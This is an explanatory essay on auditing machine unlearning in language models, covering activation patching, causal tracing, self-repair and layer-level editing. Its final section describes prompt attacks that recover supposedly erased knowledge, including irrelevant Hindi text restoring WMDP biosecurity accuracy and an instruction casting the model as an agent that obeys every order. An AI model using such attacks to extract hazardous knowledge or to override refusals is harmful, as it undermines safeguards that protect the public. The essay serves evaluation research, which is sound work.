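# Measuring how far a language model's behaviour depends on its internal layers, and what this shows about unlearning

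## What an unlearning audit has to establish

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if its training had never included certain data. There are several reasons to want this. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, publishers object when a model reproduces copyrighted books, and some developers want to remove knowledge that would help a user build a biological weapon. Retraining the model without the data would meet all of these demands, but it takes so much computation that hardly anyone will do it. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) puts the original training of Llama-2-7B, a small language model from Meta, at more than 184,000 hours of processor time, compared with about one hour for the paper's own unlearning run on that model.

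An unlearning audit is meant to determine whether knowledge has been removed from a model or is still there but blocked from reaching the output. The two cases can look the same to someone who only asks the model questions.

### How a question passes through the model

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the question "Who are Harry Potter's two best friends?" to explain their audit in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* A language model first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then uses a lookup table to turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which follows the design of Meta's Llama family, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

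Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part (often called an MLP), which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes something and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Its value for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. If $h_0$ is the vector from the lookup table and $f_k$ is whatever layer $k$ adds, the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is

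$$h_\ell = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + \dots + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

Whatever one layer writes into this sum stays there until a later layer writes something that cancels it.

Hidden states are activations, which the model computes anew for each text. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one text to the next. Unlearning changes the weights, while what auditors call an intervention changes activations during a single run and leaves the weights as they were.

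*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes three steps by which a model answers questions that name a subject and ask for something related to it, such as the Harry Potter question. First, the feed-forward parts of early layers add many facts about the subject to the hidden state at its last token, here "Potter". Second, information about the relation, here "two best friends", moves to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. Third, attention at that position extracts the relevant fact from the hidden state at "Potter". The prediction happens at the last token of the prompt because each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so only the last has access to the whole question.

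After the final layer, unembedding converts the last hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then turns these scores into probabilities. Given the words "Harry Potter's two best friends are", Llama-2-7B assigned almost 100 percent of the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". The model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again to produce the next one.

Many layers therefore contribute to the answer, at more than one position, using weights that also serve other purposes. A change confined to the last few layers could stop the model from producing "Ron" while leaving the earlier layers' computation at "Potter" intact.

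### The model that unlearning tries to match

The data to be unlearned are the forget set, and the data whose effect should stay are the retain set. Training on both gives the full model. Training on the retain set alone gives the retain model, and this is the standard: an unlearned model, made by altering the full one, should be indistinguishable from it. Chen and colleagues write the strict version, exact unlearning, as an equality of probabilities,

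$$p(f_u(x)=y) = p(f_{ref}(x)=y),$$

for every input $x$ and output $y$ in the training data, with $f_u$ the unlearned model and $f_{ref}$ the retain model. Approximate unlearning, which covers nearly everything people do with large language models, asks only that the two be close.

Refusing to answer is not enough to meet this standard. A retain model that had never been trained on text about Harry Potter would guess rather than refuse, and some of its guesses would be right. Residual knowledge is the information an unlearned model contains beyond what the retain model could guess.

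Most unlearning methods fine-tune the full model (train it a little further), but their training objectives differ. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to lower the probability of the forget set's text. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer an invented answer to the true one, while negative preference optimization (NPO) trains it to disfavour the true answer without supplying an alternative. Refusal training replaces the answers in the forget set with "I don't know" and its variants. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's hidden states on forget-set text towards random targets.

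Most of these methods add a term to protect the retain set, because unlearning can damage other abilities. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of a passage in which Harry says "Hello. My name is" and then his name. Penalising the model for predicting "Harry" there would damage its understanding of the phrase "my name is" without removing its knowledge of the books' plot.

### Four benchmarks

Researchers test these methods on a few shared tasks, which differ in how much an auditor can know about the right outcome.

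TOFU offers the most control. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors with 20 questions and answers each, and fine-tuned models on all of them. The invented authors do not appear in earlier training data, so the experimenter knows exactly where the knowledge came from and can produce a retain model with little compute, by fine-tuning again without the forget set. The benchmark is still in use. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) runs six methods on its standard forget sets of 2, 10 and 20 authors (40, 200 and 400 questions). Further questions about real writers and general facts show whether unlearning has damaged other knowledge.

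TOFU also tests how closely the unlearned model resembles the retain model. For each question, it computes a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded right answer, with both adjusted for length. A statistical test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the two models. Maini and colleagues preferred this to comparing raw probabilities because those can differ between two retain models trained from different random seeds, even though neither has seen the forget set.

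*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) trades that control for realism by targeting 200 famous people whom open models already know from their original training. The original task supplies only a name and the model, so the model may have to write its own text to unlearn from. Later users have been less strict. *RepSelect* (2026), for example, unlearns ten people at once using 801 passages from the benchmark. RWKU has 13,131 test items on the targets, including fill-in-the-blank sentences, plain questions and adversarial prompts, and another 11,379 on neighbouring facts that should survive. There is no retain model to compare with, because nobody can retrain the underlying model without a target such as Stephen King.

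The same gap affects the Harry Potter model, usually called WHP after the title of Eldan and Russinovich's paper. They wrote about 1,500 substitutions for terms specific to the books ("Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy"), ran the original model on the rewritten text, and trained it to make the same generic predictions when it read the real text. They also corrected for words favoured by a model with extra training on the books. The resulting model completes "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". Eldan and Russinovich tested it with 300 prompts, warned that such tests might miss knowledge visible in the token probabilities, and released the model for others to attack.

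*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests for dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions lie close to hazardous information but leave out the worst of it. The paper reports 4,157 questions, while the public release described in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) has 3,668. The unlearning method trains only on related papers and code, never on the questions, so it has to remove knowledge of a field rather than a list of answers. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing about the subject would score about 25 percent by guessing. A score far below that would mean the model has some information about which options are right, because guessing would not miss them so often.

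### Reading the output and reading the layers

Free-text answers need a separate measure, usually the ROUGE score. The relevant version takes the longest sequence of words that the model's answer shares with the reference answer, in the same order but possibly with gaps, and divides its length by the length of the reference. If the reference is "Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger", which has five words, the answer "Ron and Hermione" scores 3/5, or 0.6. The wrong answer "Tom Weasley and Jane Granger" also scores 0.6, while the correct answer "Hermione Granger and Ron Weasley" scores 0.4. Even "a talking cat and a dragon" scores 0.2, because it shares the word "and" with the reference.

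A model without the relevant knowledge can still score above zero on ROUGE, especially when the reference answers are long, because longer answers contain more phrasing that any fluent model can predict. Maini and colleagues measured a ROUGE score of 0.36 for Llama-2-7B on TOFU questions before fine-tuning it on the fictitious authors, and 0.98 afterwards. A score of 0.3 after unlearning is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a model that lacks the knowledge would score.

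The logit lens examines an earlier stage by applying the unembedding directly to the hidden state after a middle layer. This treats the remaining layers as if they added nothing (*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, 2026). If "Ron" ranked first at layer 20 of an unlearned model whose final output was about a talking cat, that would suggest that something in the later layers had displaced it. A blank reading is harder to interpret. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens gave nothing intelligible before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B on the text shown. A lens with a trained correction for each layer did, so the information was present in a form that the logit lens could not decode.

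### Four questions about one answer

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether "Ron and Hermione" is still in a model. "Still in a model" can mean at least four things, and much of the confusion about unlearning arises because people treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

A prompt-only audit tests whether the model outputs the answer by varying the prompt and reading the response. If the answer appears more often than it would by chance from a retain model, some knowledge remains. If it does not appear, the finding covers only the prompts the auditor tried. Maini and colleagues raise the case of a model that always abstains when asked about a person. Refusal training teaches this behaviour, which looks like forgetting when an auditor sees only the outputs.

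*Is the answer decodable from the model's activations?* Testing this requires white-box access to the model's internals. The auditor can use tools such as the logit lens or a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict the right answer from hidden states. Li and colleagues trained probes on half of their biosecurity and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half, because a model may hold more information than appears in its output. But a probe can detect information that no later layer uses, so decoding the answer doesn't establish that the model uses it.

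Establishing whether the output depends on those activations requires intervening on them. The auditor alters the hidden state, for instance by adding noise, and measures how much the answer changes. The size of that change is the behaviour's causal reliance on that layer. The output can depend on a hidden state even when the auditor cannot decode the answer from it, because the state may encode the answer in a form that only the later layers can use.

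The most important question for security is whether someone with a given kind of access can recover the answer, so an audit has to specify what access the attacker has. A customer of a commercial service sees tokens and sometimes logits, while someone who has downloaded the weights can also alter activations or fine-tune the model. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) cites work in which light fine-tuning brought back knowledge that had seemed erased. Because fine-tuning may have taught the model the answer again, the audit also needs to give a retain model the same training and measure how much of the recovery is new learning.

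When a model answers a plain question correctly, an auditor hardly needs to ask the other three questions. When it doesn't answer, those three can have different results. A model trained to refuse may keep an answer that is easy to decode and that a reworded prompt brings out. Another model may still load "Ron" into the hidden state at "Potter" even though later layers no longer retrieve it, so a probe finds the name but ordinary prompting doesn't.

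### Necessary states and sufficient states

The claim that an output depends on a hidden state can mean that the state is necessary or that it is sufficient. The state is necessary if damaging it makes the behaviour fail. It is sufficient if restoring it in a run where the behaviour has already failed brings the behaviour back.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains how to test whether an activation is necessary or sufficient for an answer, using a pair of prompts. For example, "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome", and "The Louvre is in" leads to "Paris". Patching copies an activation from one run into the other. Noising copies an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run. If "Rome" disappears, the activation that was replaced was necessary. Denoising copies an activation from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run. If "Rome" appears,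 the copied activation was sufficient. Both tests detect only what differs between the prompts. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so the tests will miss the parts of the model that process the language and the request for a location.

The two properties do not imply each other. Let the answer reach the output through two components, A and B:

| How the components combine | Damage A in an intact run | Restore A in a damaged run |
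|---|---|---|
| The output needs both A and B | The answer is lost | The answer stays lost |
| Either A or B is enough | The answer survives | The answer returns |

In real models, some attention heads depend on the output of earlier ones, so both must be intact. Other heads have backups that take over when they fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup heads restored about 70 percent of the lost effect. An auditor who damages only one component at a time will underestimate the importance of any component that has a backup.

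Restoration also has a weakness, because it can bring back an answer without showing where the model keeps the fact. In an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Damaging the head, the neuron or either word's starting vector breaks the completion. If all of them are damaged, restoring just one repairs the completion only if that one is the neuron, because its clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps. Similarly, restoring the last token's whole hidden state after the final layer is bound to bring back the next token, wherever the fact is kept, because the unembedding uses nothing else.

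The kind of damage also matters. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting models that score other models' answers, offers patching in both directions and the option of setting activations to zero. According to *reward-lens*, zeroing activations puts a model into states outside its normal range. A broken answer may then reflect general disruption rather than the loss of anything specific to the question.

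Unlike the model in the Colosseum example, an unlearned model has already lost the behaviour, so damage cannot make it stop saying "Ron". An auditor can instead look for a change to the activations that brings the answer back, or move hidden states from the unlearned model into the full model, which can still give the answer, and check whether the answer survives the transfer.

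## Measuring how much an answer depends on a layer

Causal reliance is easiest to measure in a model that still answers correctly, such as the full model before unlearning. The auditor runs the model on a question, damages the activations at one layer, lets the later layers run as usual and records how far the answer's score falls. Repeating this at every layer with several strengths of damage gives one curve per layer, which plots the drop in score against the strength of the damage. If a layer's curve is steep, a little damage there is enough to lose the answer.

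### Setting up the test

The auditor needs a score for the answer. For the prompt "Harry Potter's two best friends are", it could be the probability of "Ron". The logarithm of that probability is more useful when the answer is already unlikely, as it is in many unlearned models. A fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 moves the probability by less than one percentage point, but it is a hundredfold loss, and the natural logarithm falls by 4.6. With $a$ for the answer, $x$ for the prompt and $\tilde h_\ell$ for the damaged state that replaces $h_\ell$, the loss at layer $\ell$ is

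$$\Delta_\ell = \log p(a \mid x) - \log p(a \mid x,\ h_\ell \leftarrow \tilde h_\ell).$$

For an answer of several tokens, the auditor adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place.

Damage can also lower the score without affecting the model's knowledge of the fact. If the model no longer predicts a name, "Ron" loses probability along with every other name. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a plausible wrong one, because any change that affects both equally cancels out. They also show that using probability can hide components that work against the right answer. In one of their experiments on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the damaged run gave the right name a probability of 0.03. Restoring a harmful attention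 head could lower that by 0.03 at most, which was barely enough to stand out from the other heads, and one head was detectable with the logit difference but not with probability. Log-probability avoids this problem because it has no lower limit, though it still falls when the model stops predicting names.

The choice of tokens matters as much as the score. Damaging the state at "Potter" tests whether later computation uses what the model has stored there, while damaging the state at the last token tests whether the answer depends on information that has already reached that token. Replacing the states at every position with random vectors removes the answer at any depth, because the later layers have no other access to the prompt, so this test shows nothing about a particular layer. Tests are informative when they damage only some positions, or damage all of them only slightly.

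An auditor can damage either the hidden state or the layer's own contribution to it, and the results can differ completely. The hidden state $h_\ell$ is a running total, so adding noise to it damages the contributions of every layer up to $\ell$. Replacing the layer's own addition, $f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$, damages only the contribution of layer $\ell$. Suppose layer 12 writes the answer into the hidden state and layer 20 leaves it unchanged. Noise added to the hidden state after layer 20 will damage the answer even though layer 20 contributed nothing to it. Damaging the hidden state therefore measures how much the output depends on the information present at a given depth, and an auditor who wants to know what one layer does has to damage that layer's contribution instead.

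That leaves the replacement. These are the usual choices:

| Replacement | What survives of the original | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The state plus Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) | A diluted copy | Later layers receive inputs unlike those in training |
| The state's own numbers in shuffled order | Its length and its set of values | The new direction has no meaning to later layers |
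| Zero | Nothing | The size of the running total can change sharply |
| The average over many prompts | Whatever the prompts have in common | The blend may resemble no real state |
| The state from another prompt | Whatever the two prompts share | The other prompt's answer comes with it |

### Scaling noise to the hidden state

Noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and 4,096 coordinates, the length is about 0.1 × 64, or 6.4. This noise is 64 percent as long as a hidden state of length 10 and 6.4 percent as long as one of length 100.

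Differences of this kind arise within a single model because hidden states tend to grow with depth. In the common "pre-norm" design, each layer reads a copy of the hidden state rescaled to a standard size, but adds its output to the original, unscaled state. *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes how the hidden state grows as a result, so that each deeper layer contributes a smaller fraction of it. *LayerRoPE* (2026) cites earlier work that calls this growth a "curse of depth". *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the size of the final hidden state in such models has an upper limit, which rises exponentially with the number of layers. Because this limit doesn't give the actual size in any particular model, an auditor has to measure the lengths of the hidden states.

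Because of the rescaling, what reaches the next layer depends on the ratio $r$ of the noise's length to the state's length. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given state, so the noised state has a length of about $\|h_\ell\|\sqrt{1+r^2}$. Rescaling it to the standard size leaves the original content with

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

of its former strength. At $r = 0.64$ this is 0.84, and the noise has turned the state by about 33 degrees. At $r = 0.064$ it is 0.998, and the turn is less than 4 degrees. An experiment that used the same $\sigma$ everywhere would find the early layers fragile and the late layers robust even if the model depended equally on both.

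The remedy is to fix the ratio instead:

$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + r\,\|h_\ell\|\,u,$$

where $u$ is a random vector of length 1. The same correction applies when auditors use noise for the opposite purpose, to draw out answers that a model no longer gives.

Even so, equal ratios do not make layers fully comparable. Random noise spreads over all directions, and noise of length 6.4 has a component of only about 0.1 along any single one, so an answer that depends on one strong direction can survive noise that would destroy an answer that depends on many weak ones. Noise added at an early layer also passes through more of the model, and any later layer might amplify or counteract it. In a 32-layer model, noise added after layer 3 passes through 29 more layers, while noise added after layer 30 passes through two. A layer's curve therefore measures the sensitivity of all the computation from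 that layer to the output.

### Causal tracing

The best-known experiment of this kind damages the input and then repairs one internal state at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues called this method causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They used it mainly on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, with prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle".

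The experimenter runs each prompt through the model three times. In the clean run, they save every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") to obscure what the sentence is about. The third run starts with the same noise, but the experimenter restores the saved clean state at one token and one layer, and the model continues from there.

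Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean }h}[o]$ its probability with state $h$ restored. The total effect is the whole loss caused by the noise, and the indirect effect is the part that one restored state wins back:

$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean }h}[o] - P_*[o].$$

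Meng and colleagues averaged both over 1,000 facts that the model knew, with ten samples of noise for each fact. The noise was three times the normal spread of the starting vectors, and it cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 percent to 8.47 percent. With noise a third as large, the corrupted run hardly differed from the clean one, so there was too little lost probability to restore.

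Restoring states near the output at the last token of the prompt brought the answer back, as it must. Surprisingly, states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject were also influential. The average gain there peaked around layer 15, at 8.7 percentage points out of a total effect of 18.6. (The paper's appendix gives the restored probability at this peak as 15.0 percent, which would make the gain about 6.5 points.) When the best layer was chosen separately for each fact, the restored probability averaged 19.5 percent, so the average curve hides variation in where individual facts become available.

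Meng and colleagues then tested the feed-forward and attention parts of each layer separately. Restoring either output in a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs up to 1.6. In another test, they restored an early hidden state while holding the later feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. The early state then lost its effect, while states from higher layers kept theirs. This suggests that a clean early state helps because the feed-forward parts of the middle layers use it to look up facts about the subject, and that the lookup is complete by the higher layers.

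The method tests whether a state is sufficient, and the result shows only that it is partly sufficient, because the gain of 8.7 points is less than half of the loss caused by the noise. The method also assumes that the noise removes knowledge of the subject without disrupting anything else.

### Replacing the subject instead of blurring it

Zhang and Nanda checked that assumption by replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with another landmark, such as "The Colosseum", instead of adding noise to it, so that the corrupted prompt was an ordinary sentence with its own answer. They built 145 matched pairs of prompts for GPT-2 XL and restored feed-forward outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time.

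Adding noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, as in the original work, but the peak largely flattened out when the subject was replaced instead. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject. Meng and colleagues had tried other kinds of noise and found a similar pattern with smaller effects, but none of those variants used a real alternative subject.

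Results on a second task suggested a cause. In sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small uses certain attention heads to copy the right name, "Mary", into the prediction. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When the names in the prompt were swapped, the heads switched to the other name and otherwise worked as before. Noise split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the output of the earlier heads that direct this copying. The logit difference recovered to 1.04 after the swap but only 0.49 after noise, where 1 is full recovery. The noise had apparently disrupted the copying mechanism as well as removing information.

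They do not call the noise results false. For some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, replacing tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise. They recommend using a real alternative prompt where one exists and noise where it doesn't. An auditor who follows this advice has to find a replacement subject with the same number of tokens as the original.

The results also depended on the scoring metric and on how many layers were restored together. With replaced subjects, the effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the subject's middle tokens when scored by probability, but only 1.22 times when scored by logit difference. Restoring several layers together exaggerated the peak. For groups of three, five and ten layers, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the gains from restoring the same layers one by one. Neighbouring layers may have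 an effect together that none has alone, so a peak from a ten-layer group is evidence about the group. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend trying single layers first.

The middle-layer site at the subject is therefore less sharply defined than it appeared in the early plots. An auditor who reports that an answer "depends on layer 16" should be able to show that the result also holds with a second kind of damage and a second score.

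### When earlier tokens stop mattering

Causal tracing finds the fact at the subject in the middle layers and at the last token in the late layers, so at some depth the prediction should stop depending on the subject's hidden state. To find that depth, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, replaced the hidden states of all earlier tokens at one layer and left the current token's state unchanged. They replaced each state with either a random vector or its own numbers in shuffled order. Both replacements had the same norm as the original state, which removes the scaling problem.

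On 194 questions about capital cities, three models with 32 layers each (Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B) failed almost completely when the earlier tokens' states were damaged in the early layers. When the damage came after about 20 to 25 layers, they did as well as undamaged models. Accuracy stayed near chance up to a certain layer, then rose steeply. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also froze the earlier tokens' states at one layer and fed the same states to all the layers above. Accuracy then held up from about layer 15, so the models needed even less of the later processing of those tokens.

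A further experiment by Ben-Artzy and Schwartz makes it unlikely that random vectors do no harm only because they contain nothing for attention to pick up. They took the question "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the hidden state at "Italy" with the one computed for "France" in another prompt. When they did this in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the model answered "Paris". In the last third it answered "Rome", although the state at "Italy" now held usable information about France. By then the model had evidently moved what it needed to the last token.

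The figure of 20 to 25 layers is for the capitals task, and results differed on other tasks. On single-digit sums, Llemma-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, tolerated random or shuffled vectors only in the top 10 percent of its layers, and its accuracy rose gradually. On SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer in a paragraph of text, Llama-2-7B recovered after 25 to 27 layers, while Mistral and Yi never fully recovered. Noise at every depth also worsened the summaries of news articles that Llama and Mistral produced. This makes sense if answering a question about a capital requires a single fact from the earlier text, whereas writing a summary requires the model to keep returning to that text.

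An auditor could misread a flat curve. If noise at "Potter" after layer 28 does no harm, the answer may still be in the model but have moved to the last token. A test needs to cover both positions before it can support any claim about which layers and tokens the answer depends on.

### Compensation by later layers

Whole layers can have backups, just as single attention heads can. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that removing one layer's contribution often causes later layers to change their outputs and make up for part of the loss.

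A layer's effect on an answer can be measured in two ways. The direct effect is the change in the answer's logit when the layer's output changes and the rest of the model is held fixed. The total effect is the change when later layers are free to respond. The total effect can be smaller than the direct effect, although we might expect removing an important output to also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For example, if a layer directly adds 1.0 to the answer's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3, later layers must have made up the other 0.7.

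McGrath and colleagues measured both effects for every layer of a 7-billion-weight model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced each output with outputs from other prompts, using 15 prompts for each case. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. When they removed the attention output of layer 18 in one example, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more. They also found that late feed-forward parts normally lower the logit of the leading token, and lower it less when an earlier layer no longer raises it. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the drop in the logit.

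This model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a model during training, so its backup behaviour can't be a by-product of dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the test on single attention heads in several model families, using general text instead of factual prompts. The models still compensated, but erratically. For the same head, compensation could be almost complete on one token and absent on the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. An auditor therefore can't use the 70 percent figure to correct other measurements.

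Part of the compensation, possibly 30 percent, comes from the rescaling step. If a head's output points in much the same direction as the rest of the hidden state, removing it makes the state shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, so everything that remains grows, including other layers' support for the answer. Rushing and Nanda measured this for one head in a small model, Pythia-160M, on the 2 percent of tokens where the head helped most. The remaining content grew on about 91 percent of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, on 99 percent when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. For another head in the same model, zeroing could raise the logit of an answer that the head had been supporting. Adding noise to the whole hidden state, by contrast, usually makes the state longer, so rescaling shrinks the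 original content.

Layers also counteract one another in an undamaged model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the hidden state and found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one added. They measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, which is large for 4,096 dimensions, where the similarity of unrelated vectors is almost always within a few hundredths of zero. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

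To test whether the next layer was responding to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution between zero and twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition rose and fell almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the direction of the missing vector, partly replacing it. They caution that such extreme settings never occur in normal use and that this replacement may have a separate cause. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it cannot explain the causal tracing results on GPT-2 XL. It is present in Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, which are closer to the models that unlearning researchers now use.

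If damaging one layer's contribution has little effect on the answer, that is only weak evidence that the layer is unimportant, because other layers can compensate. The auditor can compare the result with the layer's direct effect on the output, or damage several layers at once so that fewer are left to compensate. Damage to the hidden state is harder to compensate for, because it also affects what earlier layers computed at that position. The model may still recover the answer from other tokens that hold the same information, or compute it again in later layers.

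### Locating a fact and editing it

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, it should also show where to edit the model to change that fact. Meng and colleagues used this idea in ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the feed-forward weights of one layer. They chose layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, where the feed-forward effect in their traces was centred, and the edits worked well.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the tracing result for a fact predicts the best layer for editing that fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, used ROME to insert a false answer at each of several layers, and compared the two results fact by fact. At layer 6, the standard choice for this model, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the two results were almost unrelated. The choice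 of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME scored above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so once the layer was known, there was little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested four editing methods on five versions of the task, where the layer alone explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average. Tracing still added no more than 3.2 percentage points. It also added almost nothing for erasure, the version in which the edit lowers the probability of the true answer.

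Hase and colleagues explain this by arguing that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers have gathered. Many layers could hold a given fact, and the layer that does hold it is not an especially good place to overwrite it. On this view, causal tracing does show where the hidden states carry the fact during a run, but that is a separate question from where to edit it. They still credit tracing with showing that the last token of the subject matters, which helped ROME.

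Hase and colleagues judged erasure only by the output probability of the true answer, so their result shows that tracing is a poor guide to suppressing an answer. Tracing may still be a better guide to removing the answer from the model.

More recent work has found that the choice of layer for each question does matter. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the depth at which an answer has fully formed by moving hidden states from a full model into a retain model. This depth varied widely across TOFU questions, so their unlearning method picks a layer for each answer token. It uses the logit lens to find the earliest layer from which the token remains the top prediction, then trains the model until the hidden state at that layer no longer points towards the token.

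The evaluation of TULIP used forget quality, the p-value from TOFU's comparison of truth ratios. A higher value means the unlearned model is harder to tell apart from the retain model. On the largest forget set, with Llama-3.1-8B, TULIP scored 0.72 and the best fixed-layer method scored 0.16. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed-layer method LUNAR did better, scoring 0.37 to TULIP's 0.16. TULIP also differs from the other methods in its training objective, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the choice of layer made the difference. Adding TULIP's layer selection to existing methods improved them too, which is stronger evidence that the choice of layer matters.

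This is compatible with what Hase and colleagues found. TULIP uses the logit lens to locate the answer at the point of prediction, whereas causal tracing restores states after noise is added to the subject. TULIP's training can also change every layer up to the chosen one, while ROME rewrites a single layer. A layer's importance in a causal trace is a poor reason to edit that layer, but the depth at which an answer forms can be a useful guide to how much of the model needs to change for unlearning. However, forget quality compares only output probabilities, so an answer may remain inside the model even when forget quality is high.

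## Auditing an unlearned model with prompts alone

A prompt-only audit takes little effort and any user can repeat it, so it is the baseline for internal audits. An internal intervention is worth the extra effort when it finds knowledge that a serious attempt with prompts missed.

### Kinds of prompt test

The simplest test is to ask the model the benchmark's own questions. Unlearning methods often train on those questions or similar text, so they should do best on this test. Paraphrasing the questions shows whether the effect extends beyond the original wording. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods this way on WMDP's biosecurity questions. They recast the questions as conversations or poems, translated them, removed the technical terms, and put irrelevant text in front of them. ELM (Erasure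 of Language Memory) had reduced accuracy to about 30 percent, but irrelevant text in Hindi raised it to 57.3 percent, close to the original model's 66.5 percent. None of the other seven methods showed a comparable recovery in accuracy.

A reversed question supplies the fact and asks for the subject, as in "Whose best friends are Ron and Hermione?" Because the prompt omits the name, a block triggered by the name may not activate. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) uses questions that chain two facts and leave out the name linking them, so the model has to supply the forgotten fact itself to answer. However, language models often fail reversed questions about facts they know, so the auditor should first check that the full model can answer them.

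Some prompts are meant to overcome refusal. Chen and colleagues add an instruction telling the model that it is an agent that obeys every order. This should help most when the model still has the answer and has only learned to decline. On the Harry Potter model, the instruction raised the ROUGE score from 0.568 to 0.779, while their own activation-based method raised it to 0.650.

Another approach is to place several related questions and answers before the test question to help the model recall unlearned material. However, these examples may give the model new information. If one mentions Hermione, even a model never trained on the Harry Potter books could easily guess her name. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) makes this objection to unlearning tests in general and proposes that they add as little information as possible. Giving the same examples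 to a retain model shows how much of the improvement comes from information in the examples.

Auditors can mask the target's name, replacing it with a placeholder, to test whether the unlearning depends on the name. Chen and colleagues combine masking with related examples, because without them a question about an unnamed person's best friends could be about anyone. Auditors can also continue the conversation, for instance by asking the model to correct its first reply. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) warns that tests with a single question may overestimate how much a model has lost.

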